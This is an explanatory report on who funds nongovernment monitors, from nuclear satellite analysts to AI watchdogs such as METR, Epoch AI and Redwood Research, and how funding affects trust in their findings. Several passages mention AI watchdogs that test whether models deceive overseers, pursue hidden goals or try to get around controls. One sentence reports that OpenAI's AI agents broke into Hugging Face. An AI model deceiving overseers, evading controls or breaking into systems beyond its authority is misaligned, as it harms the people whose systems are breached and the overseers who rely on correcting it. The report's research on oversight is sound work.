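# Who pays nongovernment monitors, and how far to trust what they report

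## What nongovernment monitors do and why their funding matters

A nongovernment monitor is a group or person outside the state that observes an activity and publishes findings on it. Monitors watch weapons programs, wars, elections, the treatment of civilians and, more recently, the companies that build artificial intelligence. Few could survive on what their readers pay, so foundations, governments, companies and private donors cover much of the cost. Some of these funders care a good deal about what the monitors find.

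The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a private research group in Washington, monitors nuclear arsenals. In July 2021 two of its analysts, Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen, announced that China was building what looked like 110 silos for long-range missiles in the desert near Hami, in Xinjiang. They used satellite images that anyone could buy. According to *A 2nd New Nuclear Missile Base for China*, the New York Times report at the time, Korda was searching images of the region for features that matched silo construction that researchers had already found elsewhere.

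Hami was the second of three such fields reported that summer. Bugos and Masterson (2021) write in *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* that the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research center in California, had identified about 119 silos near Yumen in June, and that a US Air Force institute published a likely third site, in Inner Mongolia, in August. The silos at Yumen and Hami stood about two miles apart in a grid. Until then, China had about 20 silos for missiles of this range. US defense officials had predicted for years that China would at least double its stock of warheads, but Kristensen and Korda (2021) point out that they had given the public no supporting details. The discoveries gave outsiders evidence to debate. Some suggested that the silos were windmills, though US officials soon appeared to confirm the finding.

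In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) count 320 silos across the three fields, but they can't tell from the images how many hold missiles. The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that China had probably loaded more than 100. Korda (2026) replied in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* that FAS had not found enough evidence to corroborate this, and that the Pentagon might be relying on informants or intercepted signals. By July 2026 the team had examined images from several companies and still seen no widespread loading, but they add that China may have loaded the silos out of view of commercial satellites.

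### How outsiders came to do this work

*Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), which reports on a Princeton University workshop, traces the idea that citizens should help check on nuclear weapons to a 1946 essay by the physicist Leo Szilard. For decades, states kept the tools for doing this to themselves. The first American spy satellite program, CORONA, failed 13 times before it returned usable film in 1960. Commercial satellite images went on sale in the 1990s, and an FAS program was among the first to use them to inform public debate. After the US and British governments made unfounded claims about Iraqi weapons in the early 2000s, more analysts outside government had a reason to check for themselves.

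Since then the images have become cheap and frequent. The San Francisco company Planet Labs operates more than 200 satellites and can photograph most of the Earth's land once a day, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026), and the European company Airbus charges in the low hundreds of dollars for a high-resolution picture. Amy Zegart, a Stanford political scientist who studies intelligence agencies, writes in *I Spy a Problem* (2023) that some commercial satellites can pick out manhole covers and that others work at night or through cloud. Social media, company websites and free mapping software provide much of the information that satellite pictures leave out.

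Zegart and other reformers hope that all this will reduce strategic surprise, in which a government learns of a grave threat only when it is nearly in place, as the United States did with Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. More people are looking, and because their work is unclassified, officials can share it with other agencies and allies. It also faces more critics than a secret assessment, which few people read. In an interview with the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, Zegart calls for a new US agency devoted to open sources (publicly available information), arguing that "secret agencies will always favor secrets." Others would give the work to private firms or increase funding for existing government units. An article from the CIA describes all three camps.

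The silo case supports only a modest version of this hope. The New York Times reported that American spy satellites had probably spotted the Hami construction months before Korda did. If so, he surprised only the public, Congress and other governments, though that is still useful. Published analysis may also teach governments what to hide. After one analyst used objects in a photographed room to measure a North Korean nuclear device, North Korea took its next warhead picture in an otherwise empty room. Nobody outside the country knows whether the analysis prompted the change.

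### The main kinds of monitor

Nuclear imagery analysts, such as those at FAS and the James Martin Center, study satellite pictures and official footage to work out what weapons a state has or is building. Conflict and casualty counters record attacks and try to establish who died and who was responsible. Airwars, a London group, does this for air strikes. Human rights investigators, such as Human Rights Watch, interview witnesses and examine documents and video for evidence of abuses. Election observers, such as the Carter Center in Atlanta, watch the campaign, the voting and the count, and publish a judgment on how well the election was run.

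AI watchdogs are the newest kind. They test AI models, track AI progress or assess AI companies' safety practices. Five of them matter most here:

- METR, in Berkeley, California, measures how long and difficult a task AI systems can complete on their own, and whether those abilities could become dangerous.
- Epoch AI collects data on trends in AI, such as the computing power that goes into new models and their scores on standard tests.
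- Apollo Research, which began in London, tests whether models deceive the people overseeing them or pursue hidden goals.
- Transluce builds tools for examining how AI models behave and what goes on inside them, and publishes what it finds.
- Redwood Research, also in Berkeley, studies how a company could use an AI system safely even if the system were trying to get around its controls.

### Mixed motives and uneven checking

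In Defense One's *Today, Everyone's a Nuclear Spy*, Zegart likens the field of nuclear "sleuths" to the bar scene in *Star Wars*. The field includes professors, students, journalists, hobbyists, companies, think tanks, advocacy groups, political opposition groups and former officials. A coin dealer in Tennessee made one of the most detailed maps of North Korea. Some sleuths want profit, some want to advance a political cause, and others want to reduce nuclear danger. Nearly all of them are obsessed with the puzzle. Zegart counted 17 major groups or players tracking illicit nuclear activity, and she thinks their effect has been largely good.

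Nongovernment monitors lack a common system of quality control. *Understanding Nuclear Threats*, Zegart's 2023 slides for a US Department of Energy advisory board, compares them with intelligence agencies, which hire people with security clearances and require formal peer review. Nongovernment monitoring is faster and open to anyone, and its review is voluntary and informal. *Spies in the Public Eye* (2022), Katharine Leede's Stanford thesis, covers 66 individuals, 44 organizations and 100 publications. It likewise found limited training in intelligence work and informal review, and concluded that these raise the risk of spreading misinformation. Zegart was one of Leede's advisers, so the two accounts are not fully independent, but Leede's rests on a systematic count.

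Ashdown (2022), in *Public Open Source Analysis and Intelligence*, treats the problem as one of accountability. Government analysts work in secret, but for a known client and under enforceable standards. Analysts outside government mostly work in the open, but it is often unclear whom they answer to, and no authority can enforce standards on those who reject them. They also choose their own targets. Ashdown sees value in a practice that two cybersecurity researchers have described, in which investigators publish a statement of a project's nature and justification with the results.

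Careful monitors check their own work. Kristensen and his colleagues compare each data point across several sources and, where they can, talk privately with officials. They also warn of an echo chamber, in which government and private reports build on each other's estimates without the reader knowing. Their own estimate for China shows how easily this could happen. They put the stockpile at about 620 warheads, close to the Pentagon's "low 600s." But they openly say they can get above 600 from the forces they observe only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos, where they have seen no widespread loading. A reader who saw only the two totals might mistake them for independent counts.

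### Conflict of interest, independence, credibility and legitimacy

Arguments about monitors often confuse four ideas. Two of them, conflict of interest and independence, describe the monitor's situation. A conflict of interest is a tie that could sway a monitor's judgment, whether or not it does. Independence is freedom from control or pressure by anyone with a stake in the finding. It comes in degrees, and a group with twenty small donors usually has more independence than a group with one large donor.

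The other two depend on people's opinions of the monitor. Credibility is how likely an audience thinks a monitor's statements are to be true, so the same group can be highly credible in Washington and not at all in Beijing. Legitimacy is how widely people accept a monitor as entitled to judge, including the people it judges. A government can reject a monitor's right to judge without showing that any of its facts are wrong. In February 2026 a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed about 175 people, most of them children. The research group Bellingcat and several newsrooms used satellite images and video to conclude that an American missile was probably responsible. Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, said the matter was still under investigation and challenged their legitimacy by saying that open source was "not the place to determine what did or did not happen." GIJN's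 *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists' Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) reports that, according to numerous news organizations, a US military investigation reached the same conclusion as Bellingcat and the newsrooms.

Accuracy, meaning whether the finding matches the facts, is separate from all four. The National Council of Resistance of Iran is an exile group that wants to bring down the Iranian government, a plain conflict of interest for a monitor of Iran. In August 2002 it announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz. International inspectors who went there the following February found a uranium enrichment plant. In 2015, while trying to derail the nuclear deal with Iran, the same group announced that a company called Maritan was hiding a nuclear facility in the basement of its Tehran office. Within a week, Jeffrey Lewis and his team at the James Martin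 Center had shown that the evidence was false. The basement was too small for the machinery, and the photograph of a lead door, supposedly proof of radioactive material, came from a commercial Iranian website. The group had the same motive both times, so the only way to tell which claim was true was to check the evidence.

Monitors without such ties can also be wrong. In 2011 a group of Georgetown University students and their professor suggested that China was hiding thousands more nuclear weapons in tunnels than US intelligence had estimated. The claim made national headlines and led to congressional hearings, and officials spent time rechecking estimates that had been correct. Zegart treats it as a well-meaning mistake by amateurs and does not suggest that anyone paid for the conclusion, though the professor was a former Pentagon official, so even this group was not completely independent.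 Other amateurs have mistaken a livestock pen for a nuclear test site, and the round foundation of a hotel for the start of a secret nuclear facility.

### Where money comes in

Because a conflicted monitor can be right and an independent one wrong, it makes sense for a reader to ignore the money and look only at the evidence when it is public and the reader can judge it. For example, the current funders of the FAS nuclear project include the Carnegie Corporation of New York and Ploughshares, a foundation that works to reduce nuclear danger, but that doesn't affect whether there are holes in the ground near Hami. But most readers can't interpret a satellite image, let alone rerun a test of an AI model. They have to take some of the work on trust, so it matters who could have influenced it.

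Funding also influences what monitors watch, so the overall picture could be lopsided even if every report is accurate. The Princeton workshop's organizers argue that the resources for nuclear monitoring are mostly in the United States and, to a lesser extent, Western Europe, and that this steers attention toward countries that American and allied leaders already worry about. They borrow the term "selective gaze" for this.

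Suppliers can have the same sort of influence as donors. Planet Labs began delaying its images of the Gulf in March 2026, during the US and Israeli war with Iran. Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that on April 4 Planet told customers it would withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone indefinitely, at the US government's request. Defense and intelligence work is the fastest-growing part of Planet's business. A casualty counter that had taken no Pentagon money could still lose its best evidence because its supplier had. Washington Post reporters instead used images released by Iran's government, which they judged to be genuine after checking them against older Planet images and lower-resolution European ones. Planet moved to restore access in July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026).

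AI watchdogs face both kinds of dependence. Much of their money comes from donors who worry about large-scale risks from AI, and some of their work requires access that only the AI companies can grant. Critics accordingly accuse them of exaggerating the danger to please the first group and of going easy on the second. Both charges could be true of different findings, or of neither, and it takes a series of narrower questions to find out:

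1. Who pays the monitor, in money and in goods or services such as free images?
2. If it is an AI watchdog, how much of its support comes from donors worried about AI risk, and how much from the companies it assesses?
3. Which way would that support push this particular finding, and how far should a reader discount it?
4. In older trades with similar arrangements, such as auditing and credit rating, did the source of payment change the results?
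5. Do an AI watchdog's findings follow its funders' views, or has it published conclusions they would not have wanted?
6. If its evaluators work inside a company, what can they see, and what can the company remove before publication?
7. Who looks for the monitor's errors, and what has it done about past ones?
8. When a government or company accepts or dismisses the finding, is it responding to the evidence or to its own interests?
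9. Given all of that, how much should the finding change a reader's mind?

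## How to trace who pays a monitor

Nearly all support for monitors comes from foundations and individual donors, governments, subscribers and clients, the parties they judge, investors, or suppliers who give goods and services free. It helps to know what each payer hopes to get and how quickly it could withdraw support. A monitor has the most reason to please a payer who could do so at short notice and would be hard to replace.

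### What payers want, and how fast they can leave

Foundations want progress on a cause, such as fewer nuclear weapons, and something to show their own boards. They seldom cancel a grant halfway through. More often they decline to renew it, and renewal decisions come up often. On Think Tanks' *State of the Sector Report 2024*, a survey of 297 policy research groups in 95 countries, found that the most common length of funding was one to two years. Human Rights Watch relies on foundations and individual donors because it refuses government money. In 2010 George Soros's foundation pledged it $100 million over ten years, an unusually long commitment. Small donors can stop giving at any time without notice, but they rarely all stop at once unless the subject drops out of the news.

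Government agencies pay for information they can use in diplomacy, sanctions or prosecutions. An election can change what they want, and US grant rules let an agency end an award that no longer fits its priorities. Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab, which uses satellite images and public sources to document wartime abuses, began in 2022 with $6 million in federal money, according to the Yale Daily News article *Efforts to find missing Ukrainian children sustained by individual donors*. The lab lost its government funding within three years.

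Subscribers and clients mostly want data good enough to plan with, which is a healthier motive than many other funders have. Janes, a British company that began in 1898 with a guide to the world's warships, sells information about weapons and armed forces to governments, militaries and defense companies. Most customers can leave when their subscription runs out. They influence which subjects are worth the company's time. Outsiders have less chance to check the information because much of it is behind a paywall.

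Some companies pay the group that inspects them. The Fair Labor Association examines working conditions in factories that supply its member companies, which pay it dues. A member wants a clean report, or at least one the public will believe, and it can resign if it doesn't like the result. Apple joined in January 2012, while it was under heavy criticism over Foxconn, which assembled its iPhones. Two months later the association reported that Foxconn's employees had worked more overtime than Chinese law allowed. One unwelcome report doesn't show whether such payments soften findings on average, and the studies of auditors and credit raters are better evidence on that question.

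Investors want a company to grow so that they can sell their stake at a profit. They can't easily take back money they have already put in, but they can refuse to put in more, or they can sell the company to an owner with different interests. Recorded Future, a Massachusetts company that tracks state-backed hackers and publishes some of its findings, had early backing from Google's venture arm and from In-Q-Tel, an investment fund that the CIA helped create. Mastercard bought Recorded Future in 2024 for $2.65 billion.

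In-kind support means goods or services in place of money. The Satellite Sentinel Project, which the actor George Clooney helped found in 2010 to watch for violence in Sudan, relied on images donated by the satellite company DigitalGlobe. A supplier may want publicity, goodwill or future customers. It can also cut off support within a day, as Planet did when it withheld its pictures of Iran from customers. There may be only two or three other companies in the world that could replace it.

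### Where to look, and what the records leave out

The monitor's own funder page is the obvious place to start, and a useful one gives names, amounts and dates. Transparify, which used to rate think tanks on their openness, offers two tests in *How Transparent are Think Tanks about Who Funds Them 2015* (2015). A think tank that left more than 15 percent of its funding unexplained could miss a four-star rating, and one whose newest figures were three years old got no stars.

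Even a good funding page usually lists only who funds the organization as a whole. Responsible Statecraft's *How the nuclear weapons industry is dominating think tank research* traced $10 million from nuclear weapons contractors to 12 think tanks in 2020 and found that few groups reveal who paid for a particular program, and fewer still who paid for a particular report. A report's acknowledgments sometimes fill this gap by thanking a foundation, and its picture credits may name a satellite company. But they seldom give amounts, and they often leave out the general grants that pay staff salaries.

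Tax filings are harder to read but also harder to distort. Most sizable US charities file a Form 990 each year, which the public can read free on ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer. It lists total contributions, government grants and income from services separately. Charities must also tell the tax authority who their largest donors are, but they can remove the names from the public copy. That copy often still shows the size of each large gift, so a reader can tell whether one donor dominates. The forms arrive late, and a charity that receives a gift in January 2025 may not have to file until November 2026. A university lab, such as Yale's, doesn't file a separate form.

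Searching from the payer's side is often quicker. US private foundations must list every grant they make, and many of the big ones, including the Carnegie Corporation, publish searchable databases of their grants. The US government lists its grants and contracts on USAspending. Searching these sources for the monitor's name can turn up a payer that the monitor's website omits, but it will miss foreign donors and individuals who give directly.

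Neither kind of search identifies the original donor when money comes through a pass-through fund. In a donor-advised fund, a person gives money to a sponsoring charity such as Fidelity Charitable, takes the tax deduction, and later recommends where the money should go. The monitor's records then show a gift from Fidelity Charitable. Some charities also collect money from several donors and regrant it, so those donors can't be traced unless the regranter names them. The monitor itself may not know who made a truly anonymous gift.

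Free services are the easiest support to miss. Form 990 excludes donated services and the free use of equipment or facilities from contributions, so a monitor could depend completely on a company's free tools and report no contributions from it. Audited accounts are more likely to include a value for this support. It also helps to read the methods section of a monitor's report and ask who supplied each tool and data source.

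A reader can also ask a monitor for a list of its funders. Michael Hartmann, who spent almost 20 years on the staff of the Bradley Foundation in Milwaukee, said at a panel titled *Think Tank Funding in America* (2025) that foundations usually ask applicants who else supports them. Some names reassured his colleagues, and others worried them. A monitor that applies for grants has therefore probably compiled a list already, so saying that it doesn't keep one is a weak excuse for not providing it.

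### What surveys of think tanks found

Only some think tanks are monitors, but think tanks have been easier to survey. Estefanía Terán Valdez of On Think Tanks presented results from the 2024 survey at Hartmann's panel, hosted by the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank skeptical of US military intervention. Most groups got 30 percent or less of their money from any one donor. But 20 percent got at least 80 percent from a single donor, and in the Middle East and North Africa half did.

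On Think Tanks found that small groups relied more heavily on their largest donor. So did groups with more core funding, which is money for the organization as a whole instead of for a set project. Terán Valdez argued that core funding matters more to a group's freedom than who the donor is. If so, the funding that gives researchers the most freedom to choose their work also tends to come with greater dependence on a single donor.

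The next year's survey, *State of the Sector Report 2025* (Ulloa, Mendizabal and Terán, 2025), describes how 116 organizations responded when their funding fell. Seventy-two percent cut running costs, 40 percent cut staff, and 24 percent refocused their work to match funders' priorities. The last figure may be too low because refocusing for funders is awkward to admit. These surveys also rely on groups that volunteer to respond, and they miss groups that have already closed, a problem a panelist raised in On Think Tanks' *Reflections on the State of the Sector survey session* (2026).

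Funder disclosure varies widely by region. About 67 percent of the Asian think tanks that answered the 2025 survey disclosed their funders, compared with 58 percent of the African ones and 35 percent of those in North America. These figures come from On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (2025), an article by a co-author of Quincy's study of US think tanks. That study found that 18 of the top 50 revealed nothing about their donors. Partial disclosure was most common, with groups hiding some names, leaving out amounts or publishing lists irregularly.

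The Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) reports that its tracker covered 75 foreign policy think tanks by March 2026, and that about 40 percent of them named no donors. The rest had taken over $25 million from foreign governments and $7 million from Pentagon contractors in 2024. Quincy suggested that this money might explain why so many think tanks backed the war with Iran, but the tracker can't establish that. Three of the groups that Quincy criticizes most sharply for promoting the war disclose no donors, so nobody can compare their funding with their views.

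The tracker also counts only money from foreign governments, the US government and Pentagon contractors. A think tank funded entirely by one billionaire's foundation would show no funding in it. Quincy started in 2019 with support from Soros and the libertarian donor Charles Koch, according to InfluenceWatch's *Quincy Institute For Responsible Statecraft*, and such gifts fall outside the tracker's categories. InfluenceWatch isn't neutral either, since it belongs to the Capital Research Center, a conservative group where Hartmann is a senior fellow. Both are useful for leads, but a careful reader will also look up the donors that each has less interest in finding.

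A monitor may have innocent reasons for keeping its donors secret. Donors to groups in authoritarian countries may face prosecution or worse, and Americans have begun to worry too. Responsible Statecraft, which Quincy publishes, reported that after the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in 2025, President Trump and Vice President Vance suggested that the White House would go after left-wing groups and their donors. When a monitor doesn't name its funders, it makes sense for readers to rely less on trust and more on whatever evidence the monitor has published.

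### Counting the funders that matter

A long list of funders can hide dependence on one of them. The effective number of funders is a simple check. Write each funder's share of the monitor's income as a fraction, s, then square the shares, add them up, and divide 1 by the total:

effective number of funders = 1 / (sum of s²)

For four funders who each give 25 percent, the result is 1 / (4 × 0.25²), or 4. Squaring gives large shares extra weight, so the result falls as one funder's share grows larger than the others. Economists use the same sum of squares, the Herfindahl index, to judge whether a few companies dominate a market.

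Now suppose the four funders give 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent. The squares of their shares add up to 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52, and 1 / 0.52 is about 1.9. The website lists four funders, but the money is about as concentrated as if two funders had each paid half.

The effective number of funders can be even lower if some of them get their money from the same source. Suppose the largest funder is a billionaire's foundation, and two of the smaller ones are a donor-advised fund and a regranting charity that the same billionaire funds. Together the three provide 90 percent of the money, and they should count as one funder. The sum of squared shares becomes 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and the effective number drops to about 1.2. The same check is worth making on AI watchdogs.

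By this formula, groups in the 2024 survey that get 80 percent or more of their funding from one donor have fewer than 1.6 effective funders. Groups that get 30 percent or less from their largest donor have at least 3.5.

Undisclosed money calls for two calculations of the effective number of funders. Suppose a monitor names funders who give 40, 25 and 20 percent of its money and doesn't explain the other 15. If that 15 percent comes from hundreds of small gifts, the effective number is about 3.8. If it comes from the largest funder by another route, the number is about 2.5. The missing 15 percent is worth tracing when the two results lead to different judgments about the monitor.

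The number measures only how concentrated a monitor's funding is. It leaves out free services unless someone assigns them a dollar value, and it doesn't show whether a funder is likely to stay. It also may not predict which groups are hurt most when a donor leaves. On Think Tanks' *When donors leave* found that after the US Agency for International Development (USAID) shut down its grants in 2025, think tanks that relied heavily on one donor reported somewhat more harm than others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

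Some groups set limits on their funding in advance. On Think Tanks' *How four think tanks are adapting as core funding declines* describes one, CIPS, that takes at least half its income from private philanthropy and caps the share from any single company or government. CIPS also names corporate sponsors in the publications they support, which most funder pages don't do.

### When the government is the funder

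In the summer of 2022 the State Department asked the Yale lab to find out whether Russia was systematically taking children from occupied Ukraine. The lab's director, Nathaniel Raymond, described the work to a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Nathaniel A. Raymond* (2025). His analysts doubted they could answer the question until they noticed local officials posting selfies with the children, many of which were tagged with a location. By early 2023 the lab had concluded that at least 6,000 children had gone to camps, and it later estimated that at least 35,000 had been taken in all.

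The Trump administration paused the program on January 25, 2025, as Psaledakis and Singh reported for Reuters, and then ended it after a broad review of federal spending. The government cited concern about waste and did not accuse the lab of errors. Human Rights Watch warned in *Trump Administration Shutters Research Lab Tracking Stolen Ukrainian Children* (2025) that the decision might have compromised evidence of war crimes. US senators also raised concerns in a March 20 letter, which Senator Grassley's office (2025) published. The State Department then restored the funding for six weeks so that the lab's data could go to Ukraine and to Europol, the European Union's police agency, and ended it permanently in June.

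After that the lab relied on individual donors, including what Raymond called "a large number of Ukrainian grandmothers." Its work on the children, which had effectively had one funder, now had many, but in December 2025 the lab was still four to six weeks from running out of money. That warning was also an appeal for funds, and it may have worked, since the following March the lab published a report on two Russian energy companies' role in moving the children, according to Kyiv Post's *Olena Zelenska Welcomes New $25M US Fund to Help Return Ukrainian Children*. Although the government had dropped the lab, the State Department was meanwhile offering $25 million to American nonprofits for work that included identifying and tracking abducted children, as the Kyiv Independent's *US allocates $25 million to track, return Ukrainian children abducted by Russia* reported.

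Many research groups could not survive such a gap. On Think Tanks found in the 2026 survey that 22 percent of think tanks had no reserves and another 18 percent had less than three months' worth. The 2025 cuts reached far beyond Yale. According to the On Think Tanks article, the administration canceled 83 percent of USAID's programs, and the National Endowment for Democracy, which Congress funds to support civic groups abroad, sued over $167 million that it said the government had wrongly withheld.

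Government funding can also cause problems while it continues. The State Department had paid the Yale lab to monitor Sudan too, in support of peace talks in Jeddah. By November 2023 the lab believed that a paramilitary force, the RSF, was about to attack the city of El Fasher. Raymond told a British parliamentary committee in *Written Testimony* (2026) that the lab turned down further State Department funding for this work in January 2024 so that it could warn of the danger independently. A government trying to keep two armies in peace talks may not welcome regular public reports that one of them is preparing a massacre.

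The lab used private money to publish nearly 70 reports during the siege of El Fasher, which lasted more than eighteen months. The city fell in October 2025, and the RSF killed thousands of civilians within days. Because the Sudan work no longer depended on the State Department, it continued after the Ukraine contract ended. In November 2026 the lab was still reporting on the war, this time on air attacks by Sudan's armed forces, according to allAfrica's *Yale Lab Confirms Saf Strafing En Nahud, West Kordofan* (2026).

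## Who pays AI watchdogs

AI watchdogs get most of their money from philanthropy, often from the same few donors who worry about AI risk. The groups differ in how much they depend on any one donor and in what they accept from AI companies. METR takes no money from the companies it tests but uses their models for free. Epoch AI has corporate clients as well as donors. Redwood Research reported revenue of $22,060 in 2024, then received a $36 million grant the following year.

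### METR

METR got its first large funding through the Audacious Project, a program run by the conference organization TED. Its supporters now include long-established foundations such as Pew and Packard, several technology entrepreneurs, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and the British government's AI Security Institute. Some of its money comes through organizations that direct other people's donations, including Longview Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the German group Effektiv Spenden.

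Coefficient Giving, the largest safety-focused donor, is not on METR's donor list. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it gave METR's predecessor about $1.5 million in 2022, according to the newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. The article describes METR's current mix of donors as a deliberate move away from that source.

METR names many funders but gives no amounts or dates, so a reader can't calculate the effective number of funders. One donor could be providing most of the money, and METR's Form 990 might show whether that is the case.

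METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses gifts "made by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models. This second rule is making METR forgo more potential donations, because Anthropic's staff are becoming very rich and many of them give to charity. The rule may not cover gifts made through pooled funds. If an Anthropic engineer gives to a fund whose managers choose the recipients, and they choose METR, the engineer hasn't directed the gift, but the money still came from Anthropic. A fund could prevent this by keeping such donations separate.

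METR does accept "significant free tokens" from the companies. Tokens are the fragments of text that AI companies use to measure and bill for use of their models, so free tokens amount to free use. METR also depends on the companies for access. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that its first Frontier Risk Report drew on the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and on unpublished information from those companies. Any of the four could refuse next time, and nobody else can supply its unreleased models. This gives the AI companies strong leverage over METR, even though they pay it nothing.

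A small part of METR's income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, which enforces the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models. METR advises the office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI systems. A regulator wants methods it can use on the companies whose cooperation METR needs. If the contract grew, it could influence METR in the opposite direction from the free tokens.

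### Epoch AI

Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists donations of $70,000 or more, nearly all with a date and an amount. Coefficient Giving has made nine grants since June 2022 totaling $47.8 million, almost half of it in a single grant in October 2026. The other gifts with stated amounts total about $2.2 million.

Coefficient's share of these gifts is therefore about 96 percent, and the effective number of funders is about 1.1. Epoch has one funder for practical purposes, although the page names eight other donors. The result hardly changes if the $600,000 from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he also backs, are counted as coming from one donor.

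That calculation leaves out Epoch's clients and partners, and Epoch gives no amounts for them. They include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, as well as the investment firm Bridgewater, the European AI Office and a British government department. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, Epoch's test of advanced mathematics. Epoch says most of its funding comes from grants and donations. Readers can use its Form 990 to help check this, but the form doesn't show how much each client pays.

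Before accepting a partner for such work, Epoch asks whether it will keep full editorial control over anything it can publish. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants do, so that its donors don't subsidize its clients. It doesn't lobby or recommend policies.

Epoch AI also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, within a diversified portfolio. It expects these investments to pay off when AI is advancing fast, which is when it thinks Epoch's work matters most. This is a sensible hedge, but it gives a group that publishes data on AI progress a financial interest in the AI boom. Epoch deserves credit for disclosing the holdings, and readers could judge them better if it also disclosed their size.

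METR, one of Epoch's clients, hired it in 2025 to build a benchmark, or standard test, for software engineering. The two groups also created MirrorCode, a benchmark in which AI agents rebuild a complex program without seeing its code. If both groups cite a MirrorCode score, it counts as one piece of evidence.

### Redwood Research

Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* treats the drop as a sign of how fragile such groups are, though it acknowledges that the tax filing doesn't explain the cause. The drop may instead reflect how grants are recorded. Under US accounting rules, a charity usually records a multi-year grant as revenue in the year the donor promises it, so reported revenue can fall sharply the next year even if the donor is still making payments.

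Spending and reserves are a better guide. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024, and its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million over two years. At that rate, its remaining assets would have lasted a little over two more years, while many think tanks have reserves for less than three months.

In November 2025, Coefficient gave Redwood the $36 million, on top of roughly $25 million in earlier grants, Semafor's editor, Smith (2026), reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The new grant would cover about twelve years of spending at the 2024 level, though Redwood will presumably grow. Redwood doesn't need to worry about next year's renewal, but it still has one dominant funder.

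The following July, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Redwood was one of the two main outside groups OpenAI brought in to analyze the breach. So one of the two groups the public had to rely on for an outside account of a serious incident had been built largely with a single donor's money.

### Trackers with investors

Some groups that measure AI progress are ordinary companies. LMArena ranks models by showing people two anonymous answers and asking which is better. It began as a public research project. In January 2026 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, according to *AI Safety*, published by the startup-market site New Market Pitch. That valuation was nearly three times its May 2025 valuation.

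LMArena is closer to a credit rater than to METR. It sells evaluations to companies whose models it ranks, and its investors need it to grow, but it has no safety-focused donor to please. Its funding is also harder to trace, because private companies don't file a Form 990. For LMArena and Artificial Analysis, which publishes a widely cited index of model performance, readers depend on what the companies and their investors choose to announce.

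### The safety-focused donors

Coefficient Giving began in 2011 and took its current name in November 2025. Most of the $7 billion it has given away came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It expected to give about $2 billion in 2026. Its other large causes include global health and farm animal welfare.

It is less clear how much Coefficient has given to AI safety. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts the amount at $336 million since 2017, or 30 to 40 percent of all the funding it could track in the field. But it also gives $336 million as Coefficient's total for every cause since 2011, which is about a twentieth of the actual total. Redwood's latest grant and Epoch's nine grants alone would equal a quarter of $336 million. Both the AI safety figure and the percentage are probably out of date.

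According to the same newsletter, the Survival and Flourishing Fund has accounted for $150 million since 2019, and Longview Philanthropy has directed $198 million toward reducing AI risk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants that Tallinn and other donors then pay. Longview advises wealthy donors and runs pooled funds, so a group that lists Longview as a funder may be receiving money from one donor or many.

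Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute. It got most of its wealth in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million. The institute makes grants, campaigns for tighter control of AI and grades AI companies on safety. Its campaigning is relevant to how far readers can trust those grades.

These donors have separate funds but much else in common. Campos and Schiff's scholarly history of the field, *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, traces it to a small group of people interested in transhumanism, the hope that technology will take humanity beyond its present limits. Many of them later gathered around the blog LessWrong and then effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money. The history cites critics who call AI safety a "near-monoculture."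 Siméon Campos is himself an insider. He founded SaferAI, a watchdog that rates AI companies and whose main funder is Tallinn.

The effective number of funders doesn't measure how alike the funders are. A monitor with four equal donors scores 4 even if all four rely on the same sources and would be disappointed by the same finding. Money from Pew or a government adds more independence than the same amount from another donor in the same circle.

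### Weiss-Blatt's $2.879 billion

The best-known attempt to add up all this money comes from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who studies media coverage of technology and persistently criticizes what she calls AI doom. In October 2026 she put the total at $2.879 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, cited her research when he argued that donors had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. Her total at that time was a little over $1 billion, and she named Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as the main sources. Open Philanthropy objected.

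The $2.879 billion combines funding from different donors over many years, and nobody has spent that amount. Her earlier totals show how funding can differ from spending. In a post preserved in the public bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, she explains that two previous summaries had totaled $500 million and $883 million without the Future of Life Institute's $665 million. Including it raised the totals to roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

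The $665 million the institute received is a fair measure of the resources behind the cause, but the institute could spend it over decades, and a charity may sell donated cryptocurrency for more or less than its value on paper. Adding the money donors gave to the money organizations received can also count some of it twice. For example, if the institute passes $1 million to another group, that sum is already included in the $665 million.

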